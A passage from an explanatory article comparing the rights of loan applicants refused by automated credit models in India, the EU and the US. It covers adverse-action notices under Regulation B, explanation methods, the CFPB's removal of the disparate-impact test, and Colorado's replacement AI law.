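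The amendment did not change the start date of the separate right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers decisions a person makes with help from a high-risk system. Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, therefore dates the right from August 2026. A lender could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until the definition applies in December 2027. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

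Lenders need data on characteristics such as ethnicity to test whether a model treats groups differently, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. Since July, providers and deployers may use it to detect and correct bias when no other data will do, provided they protect it, do not share it and delete it afterwards. Indian lenders have no good reason to ask borrowers about caste or religion, and they have no comparable permission to use such data for this purpose.

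### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing Regulation B require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards, though a bank in India could give either answer.

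The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when the refusal relied on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau, give the score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that they can request a free copy of the report within 60 days. The applicant can therefore find out fairly quickly whether the problem was a mistake in the bureau's records.

Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a May 2022 circular that a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse someone credit if it cannot work out why the model refused them. In September 2023 it added that lenders cannot just choose the closest reason from the regulation's sample form if the real reason is something else. For example, a lender whose model lowered an applicant's score because of their profession could not give "insufficient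 projected income" as the reason.

The CFPB has since changed course on much else and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders have less reason to expect it to enforce the refusal-notice duty. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. The CFPB's April 2026 rewrite of Regulation B left it unchanged. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes, none of them to the refusal notice. Applicants can also sue without waiting for the CFPB, and a court can award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

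### Are the reasons any good?

A lender can give an accurate reason for refusing credit that is still of little use to the applicant. Suppose an applicant scores 150 points on a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 200. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to choose the reasons by comparing her points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

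| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Bank balance | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| Income | 60 | 55 | 65 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the comparison with people who just passed produces "short credit history" and "too many recent applications". The comparison with all applicants produces "short credit history" and "low bank balance". Both letters are lawful, but she would not learn from either that she could pass without a longer credit history. Cutting her applications to the level of those who just passed and raising her balance to the average for all applicants would bring her score to 205. She would learn this if the lender followed the Court of Justice's suggestion and explained how a change in the data would have changed the result.

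Machine-learning models are harder to explain because they don't award points. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, measures how much the prediction changes as each fact enters the calculation, averaged over every order in which the facts could enter. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 20 per cent for people with both a short history and a low balance, and at 5 per cent for everyone else. The method splits the extra 15 percentage points equally between the two facts. The lender's letter would list two equal reasons, and the applicant might reasonably conclude that she had to fix both, although fixing either would lower her risk to 5 per cent.

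There is little direct evidence on whether lenders' refusal letters give accurate reasons. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had found lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs, and that some had not properly tested whether their methods picked accurate reasons. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University and FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, tested explanation tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the facts that drove a refusal, but quality varied considerably. Lenders can therefore explain complex models reasonably well, but they have to test their methods, and applicants cannot tell whether they have done so.

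CK's case is more serious. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite conclusion. This discrepancy came to light only because she did not accept the first explanation.

A regulator could test refusal letters cheaply by taking a few hundred refused applications, changing the facts named in each letter to those of a typical approved borrower, and rerunning the lender's model. If the model still rejected most of the applications, the letters would be leaving out important reasons.

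### Unintended discrimination

Specific reasons help individual applicants, but they don't show whether a model refuses one group far more often than another. Regulators and courts in the United States used to address such disparities through "disparate impact", also called the "effects test". This test treats a neutral practice as discriminatory if it harms a protected group much more than others and the lender could meet its business needs in a less harmful way.

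Suppose two models would produce the same default rate, but the first approves 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, while the second approves 59 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women. A lender that chose the first would have had trouble justifying it under the effects test, even if it never considered applicants' sex.

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The CFPB now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination, because the Act's phrase "on the basis of" sex does not refer to effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, Husch Blackwell reports.

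Supporters of the change think the old test punished lenders for statistical gaps they had not caused. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) describes the theories behind the test as "untethered to demonstrable causation" and welcomes a return to the statute. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* counters that the test had been in the regulation since 1977, with the support of Congress, the courts and earlier regulators. Automated scoring strengthens the case for the test, because a model has no intent and a rule limited to intent does little about one that finds a substitute for sex or race by itself.

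Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, and since 2024 federal courts have no longer had to defer to agencies on unclear statutes. The Fair Housing Act and state laws are unaffected. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules, and predicts lawsuits over the change. Massachusetts had already reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender, over a model that the state alleged had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Lenders operating nationally therefore still have good reason to test their models for disparate impact.

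### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the American law closest to the EU's, would have regulated the whole process by requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and carry out annual impact assessments. It never took effect, because the state postponed it to June 2026 after attempts to amend it failed, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

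Colorado's new AI law covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including those on loans. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the earlier law's duty of care and impact assessments but keeps duties on disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

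Banks may find the narrower new law more demanding in one respect. The 2024 Act had a rather unclear exemption for financial institutions under similar supervision, but Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* notes that the new law has none.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes industry opposition to concern about over-regulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and the EU's own delay. The legal news site LawFuel reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April to block the 2024 Act, arguing that it was too vague, forced companies to speak, and regulated conduct in other states. The vagueness argument was partly persuasive, since "reasonable care" gives a developer little idea of what to test. The objection to forced speech is weaker for lending, where companies have had to write refusal notices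 for about fifty years. Davis Wright Tremaine says the case could still delay the new law.

### One refusal in Pune, Vienna and Denver

Suppose the shop worker in Pune applies for ₹10,000 from an NBFC's app, and women in the same position apply for similar small loans in Vienna and Denver. Each has a short credit history and has never missed a payment. In each city, a model uses a credit bureau's report and refuses the application within seconds.

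In India, a lending app can reject an applicant without giving any further information. In the European Union, the lender must tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and how to request a human review. In the United States, the lender must send a rejected applicant a letter within 30 days that gives the main reasons or offers to provide them, along with the credit bureau's name and the applicant's score. The applicant has no federal right to a human review.

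| | Pune | Vienna | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender must tell her unasked | Nothing about the reasons | The refusal, any automated processing, and how to contest it | The main reasons or the right to them, and the bureau and score used |
| What she can ask the lender for | An answer to a complaint | An explanation and a human review | Specific reasons, if the letter left them out |
| Who else can help | The bureau, to correct errors | The bureau, the data protection authority and the courts | The bureau, the CFPB, the state and the courts |
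| What the lender must keep | Age, occupation and income, clearly required only for loans it makes | The information behind the credit check | The application, the information used and the letter, for 25 months |
| What changes next | Model guidance, probably not binding | AI Act logs and rights assessment from December 2027, for new or redesigned models | Colorado's law, from January 2027 |

The applicant in Vienna has the strongest rights on paper, but she has to ask for a review, and someone who needs money before payday may not do that. The applicant in Denver is entitled to less, but she doesn't have to ask for it, because the lender must give a reason to everyone it refuses. That gives American lenders a practical motive to build models they can explain, whereas a European lender that receives ten requests a year could answer them by hand.

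The records matter most if someone later suspects a problem with the model. In the United States, an investigator could compare two years of refused applications with the letters sent to applicants. In the European Union, records kept under the credit directive would show what the lender knew about the applicant. Once the AI Act applies, logs would also show what the system did, though the lender would be allowed to delete them after six months. In India, the investigator might find complete files on everyone who got a loan and nothing on the people the model rejected.
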